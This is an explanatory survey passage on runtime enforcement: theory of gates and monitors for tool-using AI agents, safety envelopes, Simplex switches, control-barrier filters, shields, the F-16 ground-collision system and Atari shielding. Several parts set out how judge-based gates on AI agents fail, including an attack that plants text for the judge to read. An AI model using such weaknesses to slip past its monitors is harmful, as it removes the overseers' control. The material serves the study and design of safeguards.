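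The extra powers also disappear if the enforcer must pass on each action of a compliant run before it sees the next one. Ligatti and colleagues prove that under this requirement, halting, suppressing, inserting and editing monitors can all enforce exactly the safety properties, provided nothing is known in advance about what the program will do. A monitor can repair a run that looks bad so far only by changing it, and if a later event would have made the run acceptable, the monitor has altered a compliant run.

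They consider this lockstep condition appropriate for interactive programs, in which an action must return a value before the program can continue. Many assistants work this way. For example, an assistant that checks an account balance before choosing a payment cannot continue until it has the balance, so an enforcer that withholds the query also stalls the task.

### What a gate can enforce with perfect information

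Ray's July 2026 preprint applies this theory to agents that use tools. In Ray's model, a gate receives the actions executed so far, the agent's proposed action and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this text contain personal data?" The gate can allow the action, block it or replace it with another.

Ray first assumes that the answers are always correct. The gate can then enforce a rule soundly and transparently exactly when the rule is a safety property, the rule permits at least one run, and the gate can determine from the history whether a violation has already occurred.

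In one half of the proof, as with the payment cap, the gate tracks the history and refuses any action that would complete a bad prefix. The other half extends the argument about confirmations. If a rule is not a safety property, it forbids some endless run even though every finite beginning of that run could still continue in a permitted way. To be transparent, the gate must allow the next action at each step, so it never stops the forbidden run.

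Replacing actions does not make more rules enforceable, and randomizing decisions does not extend enforcement beyond safety properties. Passing difficult cases to a person fits the theory only if that person always returns a safe action, and Ray's proofs do not cover people who make mistakes.

A gate may be able to enforce a rule that nobody can fully analyse in advance. An obvious check for a new rule is whether it can ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. The check is possible in a language where counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. That language can express spending caps for each recipient and "nothing sent after revocation", but not a budget that grows again with each refund. Even in this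 language, the check may take too long in the worst case when there are many rules.

### What changes with a fallible judge

For the assistant's privacy rule, the yes-or-no answer must come from a fallible judge, such as a language model. The judge scores each proposed email, and the gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that the information available before the action limits this trade-off. For a given miss rate, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and no combination of judges using the same information can get below it. A judge that also knows which file a figure came from might achieve a lower rate.

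Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a judge has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each violation, an agent that proposes 50 violations has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of getting at least one through.

Ray also shows how to calibrate the gate to keep this chance below a chosen limit. To keep it below 5 per cent over 50 actions, the gate may miss at most 0.1 per cent of violations at each step. The developer sets the threshold using a sample of known violations. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, but only on average over calibration samples and deployments.

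The guarantee also places no limit on false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything can satisfy it. This can easily happen with small samples, because the calibration method, conformal risk control, adds one miss to those observed in the sample as a margin of caution. Even a judge that catches every example therefore needs at least 999 examples to meet a target of 0.1 per cent. With fewer, only a threshold that blocks everything qualifies.

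An attacker can weaken the guarantee without changing the action, for example by planting a sentence in a web page that the judge reads along with the proposed email. If such changes can raise the miss rate at each step by at most η, Ray's limit on the chance of an unsafe run rises from δ to δ + *H*η, where *H* is the number of steps. With δ = 5 per cent, 50 steps and η = 2 percentage points, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. A stricter threshold can restore the original limit, but only if someone has verified that η is below 0.1 percentage points. Testing attacks cannot verify this, because a stronger attack may exist.

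Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when no gate is running, but after a block, one finishes safely and the other may propose a new violation. Records made without a gate look the same for both systems, so they cannot be used to predict how much useful work a gate will prevent. In Ray's experiments, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was running.

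These results depend on different assumptions:

- The theorem on enforceable rules assumes correct answers, a gate that can stop every relevant action beforehand, and blocks that have no side effects such as delays or retries. Daily caps also need a trusted clock.
- The limit on false blocks assumes that the gate does not influence what the agent proposes.
- The calibration guarantee covers one yes-or-no question and a gate that can only block. It also assumes that the violations in the sample are statistically interchangeable with those in use.
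- The extended limit for attacks assumes that the attacker can alter only what the judge reads, and only by a bounded amount.
- Ray's method for calculating the best trade-off when blocks change behaviour needs a complete, finite model of how the agent and its environment respond.

Ray states that no single theorem covers all these difficulties and that the paper mostly combines established results. That makes the individual steps easier to trust than entirely new mathematics, though the paper is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed. The assumptions are harder to trust. The assistant's payment cap and revocation rule can meet the first theorem's assumptions if every payment and email passes through the gate. The privacy rule can get only a statistical guarantee, which would be invalidated by a new kind of leak that the sample does not represent.

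### Detection and prevention

People often say that runtime verification detects violations and runtime enforcement prevents them. This fits the account by Könighofer and colleagues, in which runtime verification studies how to monitor a system, and an enforcer also corrects the system's unsafe choices.

Other definitions and tools do not separate runtime verification from enforcement so clearly. Brat and Pai define runtime verification in terms of the monitor's "response", which could be more than a verdict. In 2003, Ligatti and colleagues listed several monitoring systems that could run arbitrary code in response to a potential violation. Ferrando's AgenticRV has runtime verification in its name, but it blocks tool calls wherever it can hold them before they run. Conversely, Basin and colleagues describe an enforcement mechanism that detects a violation but cannot prevent it, because it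 can only observe the event that causes the violation.

Asking which rule the mechanism guarantees is more reliable. Suppose a monitor reads the bank's log and freezes the assistant's account as soon as the day's payments exceed €1,000. The monitor reacts to the violation but does not enforce the cap, because the excess payment has already gone out. If the freeze always takes effect before the next payment, the monitor does enforce the weaker rule that no payment follows the one that breaks the cap. Whether that is good enough depends on how large a single payment can be.

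## Safety envelopes: the limits within which a system may operate

A safety envelope is the region of states or actions within which engineers consider a system's operation safe. A state consists of the quantities that describe the system at one moment. For a car approaching a wall, these are its distance from the wall and its speed. An enforcer that waits until the car is about to touch the wall cannot prevent a collision, so the car must reach the envelope's limit earlier. The envelope only defines the limits, and keeping the car within them takes a separate mechanism, such as a backup controller that takes over near the edge.

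People use "safety envelope" for at least three different regions: the states that currently break no rule, the states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, and the conditions its developers designed it for. A car can be inside one of these regions and outside another.

### Constraint set, safe set and operational design domain

In their tutorial for control engineers, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) use "constraint set" to mean all states that satisfy the safety rules at this moment. For the car, the set contains every state in which the car has not touched the wall, including those in which a crash is already inevitable.

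A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once it is inside. If *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, a set *C* within the constraint set is safe when

*x*(*t*₀) ∈ *C* implies *x*(*t*) ∈ *C* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀.

Control engineers call this property forward invariance. It depends on the controller as well as the vehicle, because the same car can stay in *C* under one controller and leave it under another. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any control could achieve. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and could still swerve past the end of the wall. Its state is in the viability kernel, but if the only fallback is to brake in a straight line, the car will crash.

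The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which developers designed the system, such as types of road, weather and speeds. According to NIST, the US standards institute, industry and government now broadly accept it as a way for manufacturers to state what they designed a vehicle to do. A design domain of "dry roads, up to 80 km/h" shows where the numbers used to define the safe set apply, but not whether a particular car is about to hit something. A braking figure measured on dry roads, for example, is wrong on ice. Brat and Pai therefore recommend verifying that the operational domains assumed for the monitor and the fallback match the actual one.

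### Calculating the car's envelope

The car's 25-metre stopping distance assumes that braking starts at once. If a delay *ρ* passes first, the car covers another *vρ* metres at full speed:

*vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall. If it brakes immediately, it stops with 5 metres to spare. If it brakes half a second later, it has only 20 metres left and hits the wall at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h). At the 30-metre mark, the car's distance and speed are the same in both cases and it has not yet broken the rule, but the delay alone puts it outside the safe set.

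A monitor can test this with a function that is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. Hobbs and colleagues derive one for a vehicle with a braking rate of one unit and no delay. With the car's braking rate and delay added, it becomes

*h*(*d*, *v*) = 2*b*(*d* − *vρ*) − *v*²,

where *d* is the distance to the wall. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, *h* is +80 without the delay and −80 with it. The half-second also lowers the highest safe speed at 30 metres from 21.9 to 18.3 metres per second.

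The table compares five states of the car, assuming that its design domain is dry roads and that it brakes at only 2 metres per second squared on ice.

| Car at 20 m/s | In the constraint set? | In the safe set? | In the design domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m from the wall, dry road, 0.5 s delay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 m from the wall, dry road, no delay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 m from the wall, dry road, 0.5 s delay | Yes | No | Yes |
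| 120 m from the wall, ice, 0.5 s delay | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 m from the wall, ice, 0.5 s delay | Yes | No | No |

On ice the car needs 110 metres, so at 120 metres it can still stop even though nobody designed it for ice. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee, such as the 35-metre limit for dry roads, is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model. They recommend including the uncertainty in the model. For example, if rain and wear could leave the braking rate between 6 and 8, the calculation should use 6, which gives a distance of about 43 metres.

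A single formula works for the car because its state has only two numbers. For more complex systems, engineers may be unable to compute the safe set, or may find only a small part of it, which would cause needless interventions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it breaks no rule and ends somewhere known to be safe. A car can end at a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it might end in a circular holding pattern. A spacecraft might end in a safe orbit. Simulation handles changing surroundings more easily than a precomputed region does, but small errors in the measured state can matter more the further ahead the simulation runs.

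### From flight envelopes to following distances

The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. If it flies too slowly, the wings lose lift, and if it flies too fast, the structure may fail. Engineers sometimes set narrower limits than the aircraft could physically handle. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the envelope of the simpler 747 design.

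Their terms are also easy to confuse with those of Hobbs and colleagues. In their account of a common backup design, the "safe region" is a constraint set, containing the states that are within operating limits and exclude outcomes such as collisions. The smaller "recovery region" contains the states from which the trusted controller can always recover, and corresponds to the safe set of Hobbs and colleagues. An engineer who used the "safe region" as that safe set could switch to the trusted controller too late to prevent a collision.

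Cars need a more complicated envelope than the one for the wall because other road users move. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules developed at the company Mobileye. Their smallest safe distance behind another car is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f),

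or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *a* the most it may accelerate during the response time *ρ*, and *b* the least it will brake afterwards. The front car travels at *v*_f and brakes at no more than *b*_f. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula gives the same 35 metres as before. If the driving software might still accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during the half-second, the distance rises to about 39 metres.

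When the distance falls below this limit, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, then must brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula makes the limit long enough for this response to prevent a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. A car may therefore be closer than the limit without having failed, provided it is responding properly. The introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) defines each rule as a safety condition paired with a proper response. It also notes that these responses can reduce comfort and fuel efficiency. A gentler response needs a longer safe distance.

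The assumptions about the driver in front matter just as much. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the front car can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, a distance of 15 metres is enough for a rear car that does not accelerate during its response time. If the front car might stop instantly, the rear car needs 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that assuming unlimited braking would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and argue that regulators should set reasonable values.

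Even very cautious parameter values cannot exclude every accident. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot avoid a collision if one of them swerves into it. If other drivers may do anything, a car on the road has no safe set. RSS is therefore designed to guarantee only that the car will not cause an accident and will allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

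### What the driving standards define

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses these assumptions. In a presentation shortly before the standard was published, IEEE (2022) defined a "safety-related model" as a representation of safety-relevant driving behaviour based on assumptions about what other road users may reasonably do. Behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several driving situations, the standard lists the quantities a developer must bound, such as how hard a vehicle ahead brakes or how fast a pedestrian moves. RSS is one way to turn such bounds into an envelope.

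The choice of bound can greatly change how often a car slows down. IEEE's review of the research included a study in which pedestrians crossing illegally at junctions moved at 1.8 metres per second on average and 4.6 at most. The example car needs three seconds to stop, including the delay. In that time, a pedestrian covers 5.4 metres at the average speed and 13.8 at the maximum, so assuming the maximum would make the car slow down for many more people on the pavement.

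In early 2022, according to IEEE, existing regulations contained only two such assumptions. A German rule allows automated vehicles to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, the figure used above. A UN regulation for automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the example car needs 50 metres to stop, including the delay. Between 35 and 50 metres from the wall, it can still stop, but only with an emergency manoeuvre.

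The IEEE working group excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Jackson and colleagues consider perception more complicated and error-prone than control in autonomous cars. If a sensor's measurements may be wrong by 3 metres, an engineer can allow for the error by raising the limit from 35 to 38 metres, but no such margin helps if the sensor misses the wall completely.

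UL 4600 instead gives guidance on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is safe. The standard was first published in 2020 and covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, a page from its publisher, ULSE, describes it as technology-neutral and non-prescriptive. Under the scope statement from Underwriters Laboratories, design teams are expected to add whatever is relevant to their product and its operational design domain. The developer of the example car would therefore have to justify the 35 metres and the road conditions on which that figure is based.

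One design domain may need several envelopes. The patent application *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness While Ensuring the Safety* (Koopman, 2021) divides the domain into smaller parts and creates a safety envelope for each. If the example car were designed for both dry and icy roads, a single envelope would have to require 110 metres everywhere. With two envelopes, the car could use 35 metres on dry roads, but it would have to recognise ice reliably.

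Several similar terms have different meanings. NIST's "operating envelope specification" is a structured description of the driving environment, so it is closer to a design domain. A UT Austin proposal for a "confident safety operating envelope" combines the vehicle's current capabilities with the changing design domain and the behaviour of surrounding vehicles. Arechiga and Krogh (2014) use "control envelope" for a class of permitted controllers. Engineers prove the class safe once, then show that a particular controller belongs to it. For the car, such an envelope would contain permitted braking responses rather than distances and speeds.

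### Normal behaviour and acceptable states

Brat and Pai use the term in yet another way. They list "emergent interactions at the system boundary" among the things a monitor can detect, and give the safety envelope as an example. They mean the boundary between the system and its surroundings, not the edge of a set of recoverable states.

They cite *Safety Envelope for Security* (Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for detecting false sensor signals sent by an attacker. The method uses machine learning on data recorded without an attack to construct a region in which the system normally stays, and a monitor raises an alarm when the system's state leaves that region. Suppose an attacker makes the car's radar report the wall as 50 metres further away than it is. The radar and camera distances no longer match in the usual way, so the monitor can raise an alarm while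 the car still has plenty of room to stop. The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm in an unsafe state. If the recorded drives included cars following too closely, the learned region might include states from which a car could no longer stop in time.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) first describes the safety envelope as the states an AI agent must never enter, such as irreversible harm or catastrophic exhaustion of resources, but formally defines it as a set *S*_safe of acceptable states. An agent satisfies the envelope if every state it could reach, under any plan it might generate, lies in *S*_safe.

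*S*_safe can be an ordinary constraint set because the condition also covers every later state. If a car can reach a point from which it will inevitably crash, it can also reach the crash, so it fails the condition. Foster acknowledges that checking every plan may be intractable for an agent that invents its own plans, and recommends enforcing the important limits in a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent.

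### Can an email assistant have an envelope?

The assistant's payment cap limits a measurable quantity, the total paid today. The constraint set contains every state in which that total is at most €1,000. The safe set at first seems identical, because the assistant can stop paying at any time and money does not keep moving the way a braking car does.

Scheduled payments change this. Suppose the assistant has paid €800 and has also placed an order for €300 that the bank will execute this evening. It has not broken the cap, but if nobody can cancel the order, it will. The safe set therefore has to count money already committed:

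paid today + orders due today that nobody can cancel ≤ €1,000

If the bank accepts cancellations until six o'clock, the state remains recoverable until then, provided the fallback can cancel orders as well as block new ones. As with the car, the envelope depends on delay and on what the fallback can do. The rule against sending anything after revocation works similarly. Scheduling an email for five o'clock puts the assistant outside the safe set if the user might revoke access before then and no one could stop the message.

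The privacy rule is harder because nothing measures how close an email is to revealing private data. Developers can define a substitute, such as "no file marked confidential goes to an address outside the approved list", and check it exactly if the records of origin are reliable. The resulting envelope depends on files being labelled correctly. It also has to take earlier emails into account, since two emails that are harmless separately can reveal private data together. One might tell a supplier that the company has received three bids, and another that two of them were above €50,000. The supplier could then infer that the third was not, but a check on the second email alone would miss this.

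"Harmful" is even broader. Whether an email does harm can depend on what the recipient already knows and does next, and neither appears in the assistant's state. A classifier could assign each draft a harm score, but the score would not provide a known safety margin as a distance does. A car 40 metres from the wall has such a margin because physics limits how quickly it can close the gap, whereas no comparable limit applies to a draft, since deleting the word "not" can turn a refusal into an acceptance.

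An envelope learned from past emails, in the style of Tiwari and colleagues, would detect unusual messages instead. It would probably stop the first email to a new customer and allow a harmful message that looked routine.

A more practical envelope would limit the assistant's authority, including whom it may contact and which files and sums of money it may use. Foster distinguishes what an agent can do from what its user has authorised, and recommends stronger justification for irreversible actions. An office could apply this by holding each outgoing email for ten minutes, so that a mistaken one could be stopped if someone noticed the mistake and was able to cancel the email in time.

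## Runtime assurance, safety filters and shields: replacing unsafe actions

Control engineers keep a system within its safety envelope by placing a component between the software that proposes actions and the machine that carries them out. Hobbs and colleagues describe this component as a filter that turns a desired input into an actual one. The actual input must keep the system safe and should otherwise stay as close to the desired input as possible. For the car, the desired input is the acceleration or braking that the driving software proposes, and the actual input is what reaches the engine and brakes.

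The component does not depend on how the driving software works, so engineers can verify it once and keep using it when they retrain that software. It also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against it where a simple controller could meet the requirements by itself.

The replacement for an unsafe proposed action depends on the design. A Simplex system switches to a trusted fallback, while a control-barrier filter chooses the permitted action nearest to the proposed one. A shield limits the system to actions that its designers have calculated to be safe.

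### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers trust. A switch connects one of them to the machine. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues write out as an algorithm, each control step runs as follows:

1. The driving software proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the car to calculate the state that this action would lead to.
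3. If that state lies in the safe set, the switch passes the action on.
4. If it does not, the switch sends the fallback's action instead.

Suppose the check runs ten times a second, the brakes respond at once and the driving software keeps proposing a speed of 20 metres per second. At that speed, the car needs 25 metres to stop. At 28 metres from the wall, another step would bring the car to 26 metres, where it could still stop, so the switch passes the proposal on. At 26 metres, the next step would bring it to 24 metres, too close to stop, so the switch activates the fallback, which brakes fully and stops the car one metre from the wall.

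The guarantee follows by induction. The car starts in the safe set, and every approved action leads to another state in the set. The fallback also keeps the car in the set, by the definition of a safe set. The car therefore stays inside however badly the driving software performs.

The proof relies on the fallback, so engineers usually verify the fallback, the monitor and the switch very carefully. But Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that simulate the fallback during operation, where the fallback can be an unverified program because a monitor checks each escape route it produces. If the program fails to produce a new safe route, the machine follows the last one that passed the check.

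If the switch returns control to the driving software as soon as the car is back inside the safe set, the software may accelerate again, and the car will alternate between full braking and acceleration. This alternation, which control engineers call "chatter", wears out parts and jolts passengers. One remedy is to latch the switch, so that the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person giving approval.

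### Handing control back or finishing the job

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fallback. A recovery controller deals with an emergency and hands control back as soon as possible. A reversionary controller takes over and completes the remaining tasks, perhaps less well than the original system would have.

In the car, an emergency brake that releases once the danger has passed is a recovery controller. A simple program that drives the car slowly to its destination is a reversionary controller. That program has to steer, follow the road and react to traffic, so engineers have much more to verify than with the emergency brake. But the brake returns control to the software that caused the emergency, which may make the same mistake again.

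Finishing a task can matter, as with the office assistant's half-paid conference room. Blocking the €500 balance payment and letting the assistant continue is a form of recovery, but it leaves the booking incomplete. A reversionary program could take over the booking and pay the balance the next day, when the cap resets.

A machine with several fallbacks also needs a way to settle conflicts between them. For example, an aircraft flying low may have to avoid another aircraft without diving into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe integrated systems that account for both dangers when choosing a manoeuvre. These work better but are expensive to develop. Separate modules are easier to verify and upgrade, but one modular design deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft may leave its permitted airspace while avoiding the ground.

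### The F-16 rescue of May 2016

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on military aircraft, is a Simplex system with a recovery controller. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training flight on 5 May 2016. He had been manoeuvring at up to 8.4 times the force of gravity, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016).

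Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft, flying at more than 400 knots, then fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning played "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the student's instructor ordered him by radio three times to recover. At about the time of the third order, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

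On the F-16, the system has only this one manoeuvre, with a 5 g pull. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a buffer. When the two meet, it starts the manoeuvre, and it returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A single fixed manoeuvre is easy to verify in advance, and pilots already knew this one from their training, which helped them trust the system.

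The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, and the pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

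In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, to find out when an intervention would annoy them. The designers concluded that Auto GCAS should act less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment its manoeuvre would still work. Acting this late avoids false blocks but leaves little room for errors in the aircraft's position or the terrain map. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and a mode for low flying, whose smaller buffers give less protection.

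Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command for combat aircraft, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Even if these were independent trials under realistic conditions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and the May rescue was its fourth confirmed save.

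Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* now reports 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Lockheed Martin makes the aircraft and AFRL developed the system, so both have an interest in its success, and a count of saves leaves out the crashes it failed to prevent. The 2016 rescue is better documented, because the Air Force declassified the video from the cockpit display.

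### Control-barrier filters: changing the action as little as possible

A control-barrier filter starts to act before the last recoverable moment. It limits how fast the car may approach the edge of the safe set, and the limit becomes stricter as the edge gets closer. If the delay is ignored, the function from the previous section becomes

*h* = 2*bd* − *v*²,

where *d*, *v* and *b* are the car's distance, speed and braking rate, as before. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, *h* is 80, and it falls to zero at the edge of the safe set.

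The filter lets *h* shrink, but only at a rate proportional to its current value:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The designer chooses the positive number α. (More generally, α*h* can be any continuous, strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero when *h* is zero.) The distance shrinks at rate *v*, and the speed changes at rate *u*, the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. Therefore

d*h*/d*t* = −2*bv* − 2*vu* = −2*v*(*b* + *u*).

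With the car's numbers, the condition is −40(8 + *u*) ≥ −80α, which simplifies to

8 + *u* ≤ 2α.

With α = 1, the car must brake at 6 metres per second squared or harder. With α = 4, the condition is *u* ≤ 0, which only forbids accelerating.

The filter then chooses the permitted value of *u* closest to the proposed value by minimising (*u* − *u*_desired)². If the driving software proposes braking at 3 metres per second squared, the filter raises this to 6 when α = 1 and leaves it unchanged when α = 4. It leaves a proposal to brake at 7 unchanged in both cases.

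Both settings prevent a collision in the model. At the edge of the safe set, *h* is zero, so the condition becomes 8 + *u* ≤ 0, which requires full braking whatever the value of α. The condition is weaker everywhere else in the set, so the brakes can always satisfy it.

The value of α determines when the intervention begins and how abrupt it is. The table assumes that the driving software tries to hold 20 metres per second all the way to the wall.

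| Design | Distance at which it starts to act | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with α = 1 | 45 m | Builds to about 6.5 m/s² over nearly three seconds |
| Filter with α = 4 | 30 m | Exceeds 7 m/s² after about 0.6 seconds, then approaches 8 |
| Simplex switch | 26 m | 8 m/s² at once |

A small α gives passengers a smoother ride and leaves more room for error. It also restricts the driving software earlier, even when the software would have braked in time by itself. A large α restricts the software later but makes the filter behave more like a Simplex switch.

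The function *h* has to include speed. If *h* were just the distance *d*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration *u*, so the condition would place no limit on the brakes or the engine. Hobbs and colleagues say that finding a suitable function is the main difficulty for more complex machines. Könighofer and colleagues describe one method that uses only affine functions (linear functions plus a constant), which are easy to compute but make the filter overly cautious.

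The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers run their own code on a group of small robots, uses such a filter. Checking every submitted program in advance would take too long, so the laboratory treats the programs as black boxes and filters the robots' movements to prevent collisions. The robots otherwise move almost as the researcher intended, which matters because the researcher wants to study the program.

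### Shields: solving a game in advance

Shields are most common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. The agent has to try many actions, including unsafe ones, before it learns which to avoid. A shield can protect it both during training and afterwards.

According to Könighofer and colleagues, the designer starts with a safety property and a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. An algorithm turns them into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent wins if it never violates the property, whatever the environment does.

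A small example shows how to solve such a game. Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall and crashes if its distance from the wall falls to zero. At each step, the driving software reduces the car's speed by one cell per step, keeps it the same or increases it by one, up to a maximum of three. The car then moves the number of cells given by its new speed. If it moves at all, the environment may make it slide one cell further.

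The algorithm works backwards from the crash:

- At speed 2, braking still moves the car one cell, or two if it slides. Distances of 1 and 2 are therefore lost, because the environment can cause a crash whatever the software does.
- At speed 3, braking moves the car two or three cells, so distances of 1, 2 and 3 are lost.
- At speed 3 and a distance of 5, braking followed by a slide leaves the car at speed 2 and a distance of 2, which is already lost. The same happens from a distance of 4, so both of these are lost too.
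- At speed 3 and a distance of 6, braking leaves the car at speed 2 and a distance of at least 3, from which it can still stop. No further states are lost.

The car therefore needs at least 6 cells at speed 3 and at least 3 cells at speed 2. At speed 1 or below, it can always stop. The shield allows every action that keeps the car in these states even if it slides. For example, at speed 2 and a distance of 6, the car may brake or hold its speed. The shield blocks acceleration because the car would then be at speed 3 with only 3 cells left, or 2 after a slide.

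A pre-shield removes "accelerate" from the list of actions before the software chooses. Machine-learning researchers also call this action masking. It works only if the software can accept a restricted list. A post-shield lets the software choose freely, then replaces "accelerate" with a safe action, such as holding the speed. It can control a black-box program that outputs one action at a time, but its designer has to decide which safe action to substitute and, during training, whether the agent learns from the action it chose or the one the car performed.

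A shield of this kind is maximally permissive, meaning that it forbids only actions after which the environment could force a violation. It takes every available manoeuvre into account, whereas a Simplex system whose backup controller can only brake has to brake even when the car could still swerve past a wall.

A shield guarantees safety only while it runs. An agent trained behind a shield may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield blocked. Reward shaping instead penalises violations so that the agent itself learns to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues note that this reduces the risk after training but does not keep the agent safe during training unless something else restricts what it tries.

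Games also become too large to solve. The car in the example has only a few dozen relevant states, but computing a shield for a realistic environment may take a very long time and produce a huge table of results. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that runs between the agent's decisions and examines only the next few steps. The calculation has no guaranteed time limit, so the method suits agents that can safely wait. In continuous environments, no algorithm can compute a maximally permissive enforcer for every system, so designers have to accept simpler models or more cautious limits.

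### Probabilistic shields

A shield that permits only actions with no possible unsafe outcome may block every action. If a car could slide any distance, for example, the shield would block every movement towards a wall, even if long slides were extremely rare.

The probabilistic shields that Könighofer and colleagues survey use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of an action. An algorithm uses this model to calculate each action's safety value, which is the probability of satisfying the safety property if that action is taken. The shield blocks actions whose value falls below a threshold.

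The threshold can be absolute or relative. If the car's three possible actions have safety values of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, an absolute threshold of 0.95 blocks only the last. If rain reduces the values to 0.94, 0.92 and 0.80, the same threshold blocks all three and leaves the car with no permitted action. A relative threshold of 95 per cent of the best available value would still allow the first two. The car can then always act, but the shield no longer guarantees a fixed level of safety.

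ProbGuard, the 2025 method described earlier, applies a similar threshold but learns its probabilities from past runs instead of starting from a given model.

### The Atari study

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) tested shields on game-playing agents in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. Their shield simulates the next few steps in the game's emulator to look for a path without a violation. Könighofer and colleagues describe this study as an application of probabilistic shielding, although the shield calculates no probabilities.

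The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for 31 games (a later passage of the paper gives 30). Some require the player not to lose a life. Others are specific to a game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault* or not missing all the pins in *Bowling*. Software detects violations from the number of lives, the score or the colours of particular pixels.

The researchers first tested seven trained agents without a shield, starting each game from 30 slightly different states. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, only 72 had no violations in any of the 30 runs. Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by every agent and only four were satisfied by every agent. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.69), but agents broke even simple rules. For example, every agent let the gun in *Assault* overheat, although it could have avoided this by not firing for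 a moment.

Before each action, the shield simulated the agent's preferred choice for a fixed number of steps. If this led to a violation, the shield went back and searched for another path. It then allowed the agent's highest-ranked action that began a safe path. If no safe path existed, it allowed the agent's original choice. A Simplex system would switch to its fallback at that point, but this shield had none.

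The researchers tested the shield on two of the agents, DQN and IQN, with the shield looking five steps ahead. Without retraining, both agents satisfied all the properties that the researchers classed as "shallow", meaning that a violation always results from something the agent did within the last ten frames. The shield also helped with some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs.

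Most of the properties did not improve, however. With or without the shield, 26 of the 43 failed in every run for DQN and 21 for IQN. In *Bowling*, a throw that misses every pin goes wrong hundreds of frames before the miss, and the shield checks far fewer frames ahead. Looking further ahead quickly takes too much computation. With 18 possible actions, five steps can produce about 1.9 million paths, and each further step multiplies this number by 18.

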